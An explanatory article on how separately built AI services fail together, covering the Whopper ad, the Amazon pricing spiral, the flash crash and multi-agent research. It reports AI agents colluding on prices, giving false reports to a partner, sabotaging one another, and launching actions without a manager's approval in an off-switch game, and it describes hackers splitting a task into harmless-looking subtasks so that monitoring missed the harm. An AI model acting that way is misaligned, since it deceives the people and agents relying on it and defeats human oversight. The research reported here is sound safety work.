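# How Separately Built AI Services Fail Together, and How Users Manipulate the Online Systems They Share

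## What it means for separately built AI services to interact

Companies, public bodies and individuals run automated systems on the internet that set prices, answer questions, filter messages, trade shares and write software. Different organisations build these systems, usually without consulting one another, and mostly test each one alone. Once running, the systems read the same web pages, respond to each other's prices and queue for the same servers. Sometimes the combination causes harm even though every system does roughly what its maker intended, and sometimes people who know how the systems react cause harm on purpose. Computer scientists, economists and AI safety researchers study such failures under several names, including emergent misbehaviour, multi-agent risk and systemic risk.

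### The Whopper advertisement of April 2017

An early case did little damage and is easy to follow because nearly every step happened in public. In April 2017, Burger King aired a 15-second television advertisement that ended with an actor saying to the camera, "Okay, Google. What is the Whopper burger?" "Okay, Google" is the wake phrase for Google Home, a voice-controlled speaker, and for Android phones. Devices in viewers' homes picked up the phrase from the television and responded as if their owners had asked the question, reading aloud from Wikipedia's article on the Whopper, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home*.

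*Watching Burger King's Newest Ad Puts Your Privacy in Jeopardy* (Price, 2017) reports that Burger King had recently replaced that article's text with advertising copy, so the speaker would in effect deliver a second advertisement. Viewers soon worked out that the answer came from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, and some added rat, toenail clippings and a "medium-sized child" to the ingredients that Google Home users would hear. Burger King restored a more appetising text. Google, which had no part in the campaign, stopped the advertisement from waking its devices within a day of the first airing. Burger King then broadcast slightly different versions the same evening, and the speakers responded again.

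Nothing malfunctioned in what Price, a civil liberties lawyer, called hacking. The speaker is designed to record and transmit only after it hears its wake phrase, and the advertisement had spoken that phrase. Wikipedia is a sensible place to look up the answer to a short factual question. Volunteers write and correct it through open editing, and a silly edit does limited harm to a reader who can see the whole page and its sources, but someone listening to the speaker hears only a confident voice. The advertisement was meant to get attention, and a marketing professor told The Christian Science Monitor that it had succeeded.

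The result required the advertisement, the speaker, the editable Wikipedia article, and the pranksters. Without the broadcast, the false ingredients would have reached only people who looked up the Whopper that day. If Wikipedia had locked the article, the advertisement would only have been a nuisance to viewers. If the speaker had answered only its owner's voice, it would not have responded to the advertisement. An engineer testing the speaker alone, with a person asking it questions, would have found that it worked. Google's repair also shows how hard it is to fix such a failure from one side. It blocked particular recordings but left open the route from television to speaker to editable page.

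### Some terms

An *AI service* is a deployed automated system that does a task for someone, from a two-line rule that sets a shop's prices to a language model that books travel. An *agent* is an AI service that repeatedly plans, acts and observes the result, with some freedom over how it reaches its goal. Google Home in 2017 was a service but hardly an agent, since it answered one question and stopped. Some writers use "agent" more loosely. For example, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin, counts even a heating controller as an agent.

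*Shared infrastructure* means the sites, marketplaces, search indexes, code repositories and registries that many services read from or write to. Wikipedia was the shared infrastructure in the Whopper case.

An *interaction failure* is a harmful outcome that arises from how several services affect one another and that none would produce alone. Read strictly, this definition barely covers the Whopper case, because the case involved only one kind of AI service and the other participants were television and human editors. But the structure would be the same if an automated advertising system replaced the actor and automated accounts replaced the editors.

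The definition includes failures that could have been predicted. Darius and colleagues reserve the term *emergent behaviour* for behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce or explain from its individual components, and many interaction failures are not emergent in this sense. Anyone who knew that the speaker obeyed any voice and read from Wikipedia, and that anyone could edit Wikipedia, could have predicted the prank, but no one at the organisations involved had the job of putting those facts together.

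Well-made services are easy to manipulate because they optimise a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what their maker wants. The owner of a video site wants satisfied viewers but has the recommendation system maximise minutes watched, because minutes can be counted. A shop owner wants profit over the years but has the pricing software maximise this week's margin. Within one organisation, the gap between the metric and the aim may be tolerable. On the open internet, other people and their services can change the metric too, and those people have no reason to care about the aim behind it.

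### How services meet

Services affect one another most visibly when one reads content that another wrote, such as an encyclopaedia article, a product review, a code library or an email. The writer may not know that the reader exists, and the reader usually cannot tell who wrote the text or why. A language model receives planted and honest sentences through the same input. This route leaves evidence, because an investigator can often go back and find the text.

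Services can interact through prices and other signals without exchanging any text. Suppose one bookseller's software always charges slightly less than its most expensive rival, while that rival's software always charges a fixed percentage more than everyone else. Neither program refers to the other, but each helps set the other's next price. Stock orders, bids in advertising auctions, ratings and click counts can all connect services in this way. Darius and colleagues describe a hypothetical smart electricity grid in which automated traders respond to the same market and their herding makes prices swing. The scenario is based on existing research rather than an actual event, but its elements are common.

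Services also compete for resources such as server capacity, appointment slots, network bandwidth, road space, and concert tickets. A program that retries a failed request every second is harmless on its own, but ten thousand copies of it can keep a struggling server from recovering. In such cases there may be no messages or prices to examine, and the operator of each program sees only that somebody else's system has become slow.

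Real cases often mix these routes. In an electricity grid, the price is a signal and power is the scarce resource, so software that reacts to a low price changes how much power is left for everyone else.

### Where the idea comes from

Telephone engineers ran into the problem in the 1980s and called it *feature interaction*. Digital exchanges let telephone companies sell add-ons such as call waiting, call forwarding and call screening, and engineers found that features that worked on their own could defeat each other. For example, a parent might bar the home telephone from calling a certain number. A child then rings a friend who has set up forwarding to that number. The screening feature checks only the number dialled, so it allows the call, and the forwarding feature redirects it to the barred number. As long as one company ran the exchange, it could at least list its features and test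 them in pairs.

Jeffrey Mogul, a computer scientist, broadened the point in a 2006 paper on emergent misbehaviour in complex software systems. He collected cases in which computer systems went wrong without any single component being broken, and proposed sorting them by type. His types included thrashing, where a system spends its effort switching between tasks and finishes none of them, as well as deadlock, oscillation and unwanted synchronisation. Hardly any of this depended on artificial intelligence, which shows that such failures can occur without cleverer components. Darius and colleagues count the lack of artificial intelligence as a limit of the paper, and add that it does not discuss effects on society at large.

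Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, brought the idea of many services into the debate about advanced AI. Drexler argued against assuming that powerful AI must be one agent with long-range aims of its own. He expected a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, and thought this could be safer. He treated interaction largely as a tool for developers, who can have some systems check and criticise the work of others. He also addressed the worry that the checkers might collude with the systems they check, and argued that developers could prevent this by making the systems differ in their knowledge, abilities and roles.

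That argument assumes that someone chooses which systems take part and what passes between them. A company can do this for its own services, but nobody does it for the open internet, where systems join without being invited. Even a designed arrangement leaves safety questions open. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note that a growing number of proposals for safer AI, including Drexler's, rely on several systems without treating their interaction as a subject in itself. They list collusion within such schemes as a safety problem.

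The report by Hammond and colleagues, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the fullest survey of the field. David Manheim had classified several multi-agent failures in 2019, but Hammond and colleagues classify them by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two self-driving cars are both trying to avoid a crash but follow incompatible rules about who gives way. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, as when competing sellers' pricing systems keep prices high together.

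Conflict is the type that matters most for how developers think about safety. Much safety work aims at *alignment*, meaning that a system does what the people it serves want. If two patients want the last appointment on Friday, and each has a perfectly obedient agent, the agents will compete for it by whatever means their instructions allow. Making the agents more obedient won't settle the dispute and may intensify it. Hammond and colleagues therefore hold that aligning each agent with its own user cannot prevent conflict between users whose interests diverge.

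The report acknowledges that the three types do not cover everything. In some cases the agents' goals hardly matter, and the trouble comes from their incompetence or vulnerabilities. In the Whopper case, for example, the speaker had nothing to gain or lose and simply answered whoever spoke. To cover such cases, the report adds seven *risk factors*, conditions that can lead to a failure whatever the agents want. They include private information, security weaknesses specific to groups of agents, feedback between systems that adapt to each other, and network effects, in which a small change in a few agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group.

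### Why the subject has grown, and how experts rank it

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, with many working in controlled places such as automated warehouses. They gave reasons to expect this to change quickly. An agent that acts and adapts by itself has a competitive advantage over a system that waits for a person. Software is also easy to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of one training run over millions of instances. By late 2026, agents that browse websites, write and run code, and operate other companies' software are ordinary commercial products.

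The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of services. Among *n* services there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten services make 45 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. A failure like the Whopper one involves at least three parts, and a thousand services contain more than 166 million groups of three. Most of these groups will never interact, but a developer who tests one service has no list of the ones that will.

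Expert opinion on how much these interactions matter is harder to interpret than a single ranking suggests. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. One kind of risk was "multi-agent risks", which covered conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses, and 109 of the experts claimed expertise in it.

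The expert panel put the chance of multi-agent risks causing a catastrophe by 2030 at between 5 and 10 per cent, assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Multi-agent risks were not among the five risks rated most severe or the five that experts most often named as a top concern. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks ranked highest for severity. The estimates average the personal judgements of AI risk specialists, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do.

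The comments suggest another reason for caution about the ranking. One expert described multi-agent systems as more a catalyst of other risks than a risk of their own. If so, a survey that lists risks separately will count much of the harm from these systems under other labels, such as counting an attack by cooperating agents as a cyberattack. Another expert feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents while depending on them too heavily to switch them off. *Expert Survey* (2025), a separate survey on research priorities, scored topics by importance multiplied by tractability, and work on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked high.

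The Delphi panel also disagreed about who should act. One participant wanted the companies that carry traffic between agents to require authentication for every sensitive request. Saeri and colleagues think more data will not settle whether such infrastructure providers should be responsible for multi-agent risks at all, because the answer depends on how much blame belongs to a distant cause and how much to a near one.

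## How these failures differ from the failures of a single system

Blame is easier to assign when one system fails on its own. Programs sometimes satisfy the wording of a goal but miss its purpose. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives examples such as returning an empty list, which counts as sorted, and deleting the file that contains the target output. Anyone can reproduce such a *single-system failure* by running the program alone, and the developer can correct it by changing the goal, training or code.

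An interaction failure can occur even when every service has passed its developer's tests, because safety does not always *compose*. A property composes if the whole has it whenever every part does. For example, if no parcel in a van contains glass, the load contains no glass. Fire safety does not compose, because two chemicals that are harmless in separate parcels may ignite if they mix. Likewise, AI services that are harmless separately can cause harm together when one service's actions change the effect of another's.

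Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of AI systems can lack a safety property that all its members have, and can have a dangerous capability that none of them has. One case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to split the work into subtasks that looked harmless, then had other Claude agents carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring missed the harm because no single subtask revealed it.

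### A definition and five modes

Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that can do well in some circumstances damages its own results through its behavior because of what other agents do. This can happen with or without malice and with agents of any type. The definition is narrower than *interaction failure* in one respect, because it requires an agent to damage its own results. If competing sellers' pricing programs collude, the interaction harms customers but benefits the sellers, so it doesn't meet Manheim's definition.

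Manheim distinguishes five modes:

- *Accidental steering*: several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate, where actions that used to help do harm.
- *Coordination failure*: agents with compatible goals clash, as when research teams spend so much effort competing for grants that less remains for research.
- *Adversarial optimisation*: an opponent exploits the gaps in a victim's picture of the world, as when a chess program picks the openings its rival plays worst.
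- *Input spoofing and filtering*: an opponent feeds the victim false evidence or hides true evidence, for example by posting fake reviews or discouraging unhappy customers from writing real ones.
- *Goal co-option*: an opponent controls a computer system that the victim runs on or relies on, and uses it to change the victim's goal, data or output.

Accidental steering and coordination failure can happen without bad intent, while the other three modes require an opponent. The Whopper prank most closely resembles input spoofing, one of those three. The examples mostly involve two parties, and Manheim acknowledges that larger groups may fail in other ways.

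### A threshold that no solo test finds

One of Manheim's models of accidental steering is simple enough to work through by hand. Each service raises a quantity *x* of its own, and *x* is also the metric by which its operator judges it. All the services share one goal, *G*, which depends on the sum of every *x*:

*G* = *a* + (sum of all *x*), as long as the sum is at most *T*

*G* = *a* − (sum of all *x*), once the sum exceeds *T*

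Let *a* = 0 and *T* = 10, and suppose three services each set *x* to 4. One service alone gives a sum of 4, so *G* is 4. Two services give 8. With all three, the sum is 12, which is over the threshold, so *G* drops to −12.

An engineer who tests one service alone will see *G* rise by exactly one unit for every unit of *x*. The metric would appear to match the goal perfectly up to *x* = 10, far beyond the planned setting. Testing the services in pairs wouldn't reveal the problem either. After the collapse, each operator's metric is still 4, so no operator can see a fault in their own figures. Switching off any one of the three services would bring *G* back up to 8, so each was necessary for the loss and none is more its cause than the others.

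A limit on each service helps only if someone knows how many services there are. If all three stop at 3, the sum is a safe 9, but a fourth service with the same limit brings it back to 12. On the open internet, no operator knows how many services there are. The failure also doesn't depend on rivalry, because all the services in the model have the same goal and only lack access to one another's *x*.

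The sudden reversal at *T* is a simplification, because damage often builds up gradually and gives operators some warning. But Manheim compares the model to overfishing, where each fleet sees only its local stock and the whole population collapses once the combined catch passes some level. Operators often don't know where such a limit is until they have passed it.

### Rules for the whole and rules for each part

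Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) describe the same gap in terms of specifications in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*. A designer has a *global specification* of what the whole system should do. An individual agent usually can't follow it directly, because the agent sees only part of the situation and nobody can easily work backwards from a joint result to the right action for each agent. The designer therefore writes a *local specification* for each agent, usually by choosing what it observes and what earns it a reward.

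Errors can arise in two ways. An agent may occasionally fail to meet its local specification, which is the familiar problem of single systems. The local specifications may also not guarantee the global one, so the system can fail even if every agent is flawless. Altmann and colleagues use the term *emergence* for behaviour in which the local specifications *F*₁, *F*₂, …, *F*ₙ are all true but the global specification *F*\* is false.

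They demonstrated this in gridworlds, small simulated boards where agents move one square at a time. An agent lost 1 point for each step and gained 50 for each target. Some agents planned a route, and others learned one by trial and error. The team developed each agent without the other present and then put the two on the same board, as might happen in a factory that buys robots from two vendors.

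In the first task, two agents had to collect all the coins on a board as quickly as possible. In 15 of 20 randomly generated coin layouts, both headed for the same coin, the nearer agent took it and went on to the next, and the other trailed behind for the rest of the run without collecting anything. In the second task, each agent had to reach a target in the other's room through a single doorway. Either agent would have walked straight through if the doorway had been empty, but both started at the same distance from it, arrived together, and blocked each other until the run ended at its 30-step limit.

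The repairs were small. The team changed the cost of some squares for the planning agents, and both then reached their targets in an average of 16.8 steps. The team also had one of the learning agents make a short detour first, which brought the average to 13 steps, although training had succeeded in only six of ten attempts. These repairs were possible because one team controlled both agents and had watched them meet. Two vendors working separately would have had no reason to add a detour, because it only makes an agent slower when it is tested alone.

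### The two kinds of failure compared

| | Single-system failure | Interaction failure |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lies | In one system's goal, training or design | In the combination, even if each system meets its own specification |
| What a solo test shows | The failure, if the test covers the right conditions | Normal behaviour |
| Who can fix it | The system's developer or operator | Often no single party, but several operators together or whoever runs the shared infrastructure |
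| Who answers for it | Usually the developer or operator | Unclear, since each party can show that its own system worked |
| What access a manipulator needs | Usually the system itself, through an account, its training data or its code | Often only something the system reads or reacts to, such as a public page, a price or a review |

Real cases can fall between the two columns. Google's engineers could have found the Whopper problem by testing a single speaker in the laboratory, with a recorded advertisement as a stand-in for the other party. A tester can always add stand-ins like this, but has to know which ones are needed.

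The access a manipulator needs also varies. Goal co-option requires control over something the victim runs on or relies on, which may be as hard to get as direct access. By contrast, in electricity markets where software sets prices by known rules, the owner of power plants or lines can move the price by timing their maintenance, with no access to the software. Manheim cites the energy company Enron, which legally profited in this way.

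*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that those who deploy agents, enable their actions or give them resources should remain identifiable and accountable. This would prevent operators from blaming the machines, but it would not settle how the three operators in the threshold example should divide the loss, since each did the same thing and none could see the others.

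### Experiments with language-model agents

The gridworld agents were simple, and one might expect language models to notice one another and adjust. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of language-model agents for 15 kinds of failure in small simulated settings.

In one setting, three agents had five rounds to divide the three required steps of a project among themselves, with each agent able to hold only one step. When two of the steps offered little reward for the time they took, the team failed in all three runs, even though the agents were told that the project would fail if any step remained unassigned. The agents put off claiming the unattractive steps, waiting for another agent to take them. An agent working alone could not have failed this way because it would have had no other agent to wait for.

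In another experiment, three agents sold identical goods that cost them 10 each, and the one with the lowest price won the sale. Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices climbed over ten rounds or stayed at a high level. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five with added advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when the agents also had a patient, long-term persona. Five runs per version are too few to establish that the wording caused the difference. The agents could also message one another, so the experiment does not show that prices would rise without communication.

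A third experiment gave one agent a full map of hidden rewards and made it the only source of information for a second agent. Both were told to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. Over eight trials, 72 of the informed agent's 128 reports were false. In one round it reported a square worth 2 points as worth 0 and a square worth 1 as worth 2, then took the 2-point square after its partner had chosen the 1-point square. This is less clearly an interaction failure than the unclaimed steps, because the false reports all came from one agent. A developer could have caught them by testing that agent with a scripted partner and checking its reports against the map.

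An experiment with a shared queue for a graphics processor gives the clearest evidence about where to make repairs. Three agents needed a total of 30 hours of computing, but only 20 hours were cheap. An agent that had finished a stage of its work could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, two of the agents tended to promote each other, and the third could not finish. With a fee of $80 per use, the alliance was brief and the third agent was left unable to finish in fewer runs. The agents and their aims were the same in both versions, so the improvement came from changing a rule of the queue. Across the study, telling agents to behave fairly or avoid collusion was often not enough.

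Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address the composition question more directly in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. The team, mostly from Anthropic, gave the same tasks to a single agent and to an organisation of agents running on the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks were to write consultancy proposals, in scenarios based on conduct that US federal agencies had formally alleged to be unlawful. The other two were to build software for recommending news and for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In each task, ignoring ethics could produce better business results.

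With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a 1-to-7 ethics scale based on the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. They also refused more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals. A language model did the grading, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing where each came from. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and the organisations' averaged 0.38.

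The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, managers split the work into narrow pieces, and an agent preparing a financial projection or searching the web did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Second, warnings did not spread. Agents that raised ethical concerns by email got no answer, and their colleagues then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, even though its own algorithm was more balanced.

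The effect varies greatly by model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in consultancy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.142 in the news task because the newer model improved the single agent and the organisation equally. OpenAI's models showed little or no gap, but this is only weakly reassuring because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and organisations of GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

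### Copies of one model

All the agents in an organisation of this kind run on one model, and one designer decides who does what. Failures among them are technically interaction failures, since a single agent does better on the same task, but in practice they are easier to deal with than failures among separately built services. The company that runs the group can test the agents together, read all their messages and change the arrangement, and there is little doubt about who is responsible for the result. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face, belongs in this category.

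If something in the copies' surroundings leads one to misbehave, the others are likely to follow, so Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family. But copies do not always act together. Anthropic has seen Claude agents sabotage one another after it gave them conflicting goals.

Evidence from copies therefore transfers only in part to services from different organisations. The findings about splitting up tasks probably do transfer. When a travel agent hands a booking to another company's service, it passes on a narrow instruction that may leave out limits the customer set, and no manager oversees both halves of the task.

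### Agents that accept correction only when alone

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. Researchers often study this with the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the game, an agent doesn't know how much an action it is considering is worth to the person in charge. It can act at once, wait for approval, or switch itself off. If the person reliably stops harmful actions, waiting is never worse than acting at once.

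But people make mistakes, so an agent that waits risks having a person block a good action. It should wait only if it is unsure enough. Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how erratic the person's choices are. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that the agent is corrigible exactly when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). When σ and β both equal 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5.

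They then add a second agent. Each agent controls one advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the result is 40 per cent of the first campaign's value plus 60 per cent of the second's. When the other agent is switched off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so each is corrigible.

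The calculation changes when both agents are switched on. If the second agent launches without asking, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting. If the first launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. Both launching without the manager's approval is the only outcome in which neither agent gains by changing its own choice. Yet if both waited, the first would expect 0.39 and the second 0.40. Each launches because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money.

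The proof also shows that corrigibility does compose when the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values. The other campaign then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, which cancels out when the agent compares them, so an agent that would wait alone still waits however many others there are. A small departure from this rule can break the result. If an agent expects 0.4 from its own action and running both adds a bonus of 0.15, the relevant figure becomes 0.55, above the limit of 0.5.

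The advertising agents were already close to that limit, so their preference for waiting was slight from the start. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under several other rules for combining values. These results are for idealised agents that calculate expected values exactly, and they do not measure how often deployed services behave this way.

### Could a capable enough system anticipate the others?

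A sceptic might say that these systems failed because they modelled their surroundings poorly, and that a more capable system would model the other services and allow for them. On this view, an interaction failure is a single-system failure in which the faulty part is the system's model of the other services.

Manheim partly agrees with this diagnosis, tracing all five failure modes to models that do not fully account for other agents, but replies that no system can have a complete model because every model simplifies what it represents. Poker shows how fast the difficulty grows. Manheim calculates that the cards in Texas Hold'em allow about 2.8 trillion situations with two players and more than a thousand times as many with three, before anyone has bet. Once betting starts, each player must also guess what the others are thinking, including what they think about that player. Poker is still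 a relatively simple case, because the deck is fixed and the players are known.

This shows that some error will always remain, but not that it must do harm. Programs using approximate models have beaten the best human players at two-player poker. In the threshold example, a rough estimate of the total is enough to show that a service should slow down. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 also support the sceptic's view, because a better model nearly closed the ethics gap in two of three settings without any change to the organisation.

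Agents can fail together even when each knows about the others. Two agents at a doorway may each understand the situation perfectly and still get stuck if both go forward or both stand aside. They need a rule about who goes first, and neither can establish one alone. Three services that must cut their total from 12 to 10 have the same problem, because many different cuts would work and even a perfect forecast would not determine which one to use.

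In the off-switch game, better prediction can even cause the failure. The model assumes that the advertising agents know each other's beliefs, and they still launch without approval. Agrawal and colleagues give a starker example in an earlier version of the paper, with invented payoffs for two countries' cyber-defence systems. Alone, each system gets 5 for waiting for human approval and 4 for acting. If both wait, each gets 6. But if one acts, the other gets 3 for acting and 2 for waiting. If each system predicts that the other will act, each does best by acting too, which makes both predictions correct.

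Developers need a standard of safety that is fixed in advance. The sceptic could instead say that a system that does harm in combination with others was never safe, but then no developer could check safety before release, because it would depend on which other services appeared later. Großmann objects to a similar move in debates about alignment. If any bad outcome counts as proof that a system was misaligned, the label explains every failure and no test can refute it.

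Großmann also concedes that none of the experiments on groups of agents, including the one by Shen and colleagues, shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The strict claim that safe parts can make an unsafe whole therefore rests on constructed cases such as the threshold and the off-switch game. The experiments support the weaker claim that safety training which works on a single agent does not reliably carry over to a group, and this claim is of more immediate use to developers.

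## Feedback loops between services that react to each other

A *feedback loop* occurs when a service's output changes its own later input. If the loop runs through another organisation's service, each operator sees only its own part. Such a loop can turn a small change into a large one even when nobody is attacking and every program works correctly. Simple arithmetic is often enough to predict when this will happen.

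### A book about flies for $23.7 million

In spring 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, and two sellers offered new copies for well over a million dollars each. Both sellers' prices rose the next day. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the rules that set these prices.

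Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one, so each full round multiplied both prices by about 1.2684. When the laboratory first looked, bordeebook's copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Ten rounds multiply that price by 10.78, which gives the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) quotes a CNN report that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, which fits one round a day. At that pace, a copy that started at $100 would have taken about six weeks to reach the price the laboratory first saw.

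Both rules had a plausible purpose. Profnath presumably owned a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Bordeebook's rule is odder, because it always made its copy more expensive than profnath's. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook didn't have the book. It had over 125,000 customer ratings to profnath's 8,000, and could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a seller they trusted. If one did, bordeebook would buy profnath's copy and send it on, so it had to charge more than profnath to cover the purchase.

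Either program would have been harmless if its competitor's price had stayed fixed. If that price had been $40, profnath would have settled at $39.93 and bordeebook at $50.82.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. But the pricing rules seem to have stayed in place after the reset. By 23 April the price was back up to $237.19, according to Kent Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reports that profnath had stopped competing three days later. Bordeebook was then asking $956.98 for a used copy, while a larger seller offered one in better condition for $197.67.

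### When a loop runs away

If the two multipliers are *a* and *b*, each full round multiplies both prices by *ab*. The prices keep rising if *ab* is greater than 1 and keep falling if it is less than 1. Eisen notes that the spiral needed only a product above 1, and he doubts that the case he came across was the only one.

When each seller's price is purely a multiple of the other's, a loop that dies down takes both prices towards zero. If each seller charged 0.9983 times the other's price, both prices would halve in about 204 rounds. But most sellers have costs, and a rule that includes them can settle at a sensible price. Suppose each seller charges $10 plus half the other's price. Both prices settle at $20. If one seller posts $28 by mistake, the other responds with $24 and the first then charges $22, so the $8 error shrinks to $2 in one round. If each seller added 1.2 times the other's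 price instead of half, an extra $8 on one price would grow to $11.52 in one round.

With more services, the responses form a square table, or matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is how much service *i* changes its output when the output of service *j* rises by one unit. For some patterns of change, one step multiplies the whole pattern by a single factor, called an *eigenvalue*. Eigenvalues can be negative or complex, which makes the changes swing back and forth, but only their size determines whether the pattern grows or shrinks. Every disturbance eventually dies out if the largest eigenvalue is below 1 in size, while some grow until something outside the rules stops them if it is above 1. For the two booksellers, the largest size is the square root of *ab*, which is above 1 exactly when *ab* is.

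Adding services can make a stable market unstable even if they all follow the same pricing rule. Suppose every service raises its price by 40 cents for each dollar that any one rival adds. The largest eigenvalue is then 0.4 times the number of rivals, which is 0.4 with two services, 0.8 with three and 1.2 with four. The market becomes unstable when the fourth service joins because the eigenvalue then exceeds 1. Testing the services in pairs would not reveal this, since the product of the two responses in each pair is only 0.16.

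Most real services do not respond in exact proportion to their inputs. For these services, the condition applies only to small disturbances around a steady state, so a market that absorbs small shocks may still fail under a large one.

### Delays and limits

In a loop like the booksellers', delay slows the growth but doesn't prevent it. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* points out that the programs seemed to check prices only once a day, which kept the prices from climbing even higher. If they had checked every minute, the rise from $2.2 million to $23.7 million would have taken ten minutes.

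Delay does more damage in loops that correct errors. A program might try to keep a shared queue at a target length by changing it each minute by 1.2 times the current gap, in the opposite direction. With fresh figures, a queue that is 10 jobs too long goes to 2 too short, then 0.4 too long, and soon settles. With the same rule and target but figures that are one minute old, the queue goes from 10 too long to 2 too short, 14 too short, 11.6 too short, 5.2 too long and then 19.1 too long, and the swings keep growing.

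A price cap limits how high the multipliers can raise prices but doesn't change the multipliers themselves. If bordeebook had refused to charge more than $200, its price would have climbed to $200 and stayed there, with profnath's at $199.66. Both copies would still have been overpriced, but by an amount that a customer might have attributed to rarity. Unlike a cap, a limit that pauses the services or alerts a person can break the loop.

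### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Much faster programs were involved on May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote the official account, which the CFTC lists as *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, adds an analysis of who traded what, based on non-public account-level records.

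The trouble centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on an already volatile day, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it held. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

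This rule normally keeps a large seller from swamping the market, since heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts among themselves. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next, and if 20,000 did, it would try to sell 1,800, whether or not anyone new wanted to hold them. The program's own sales also counted toward the volume, but they could sustain the loop on their own only if each contract sold led to about 11 contracts of trading in total.

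High-frequency traders, whose programs trade many times a second and keep few contracts for long, were among the first buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues identify 16 such accounts, which made 34 per cent of the trading volume in the three days before the crash. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Slower intermediaries, whom the researchers call market makers, never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold around 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, far more than the high-frequency traders and market makers together would take on.

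Other traders bought most of the excess, and some of them probably sold shares at the same time to profit from the gap between the two markets. Such trades spread a fall in futures prices to the stock market. Shortly before 2:45 p.m., the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had built up earlier, and prices fell further. By 2:45:28 there were offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

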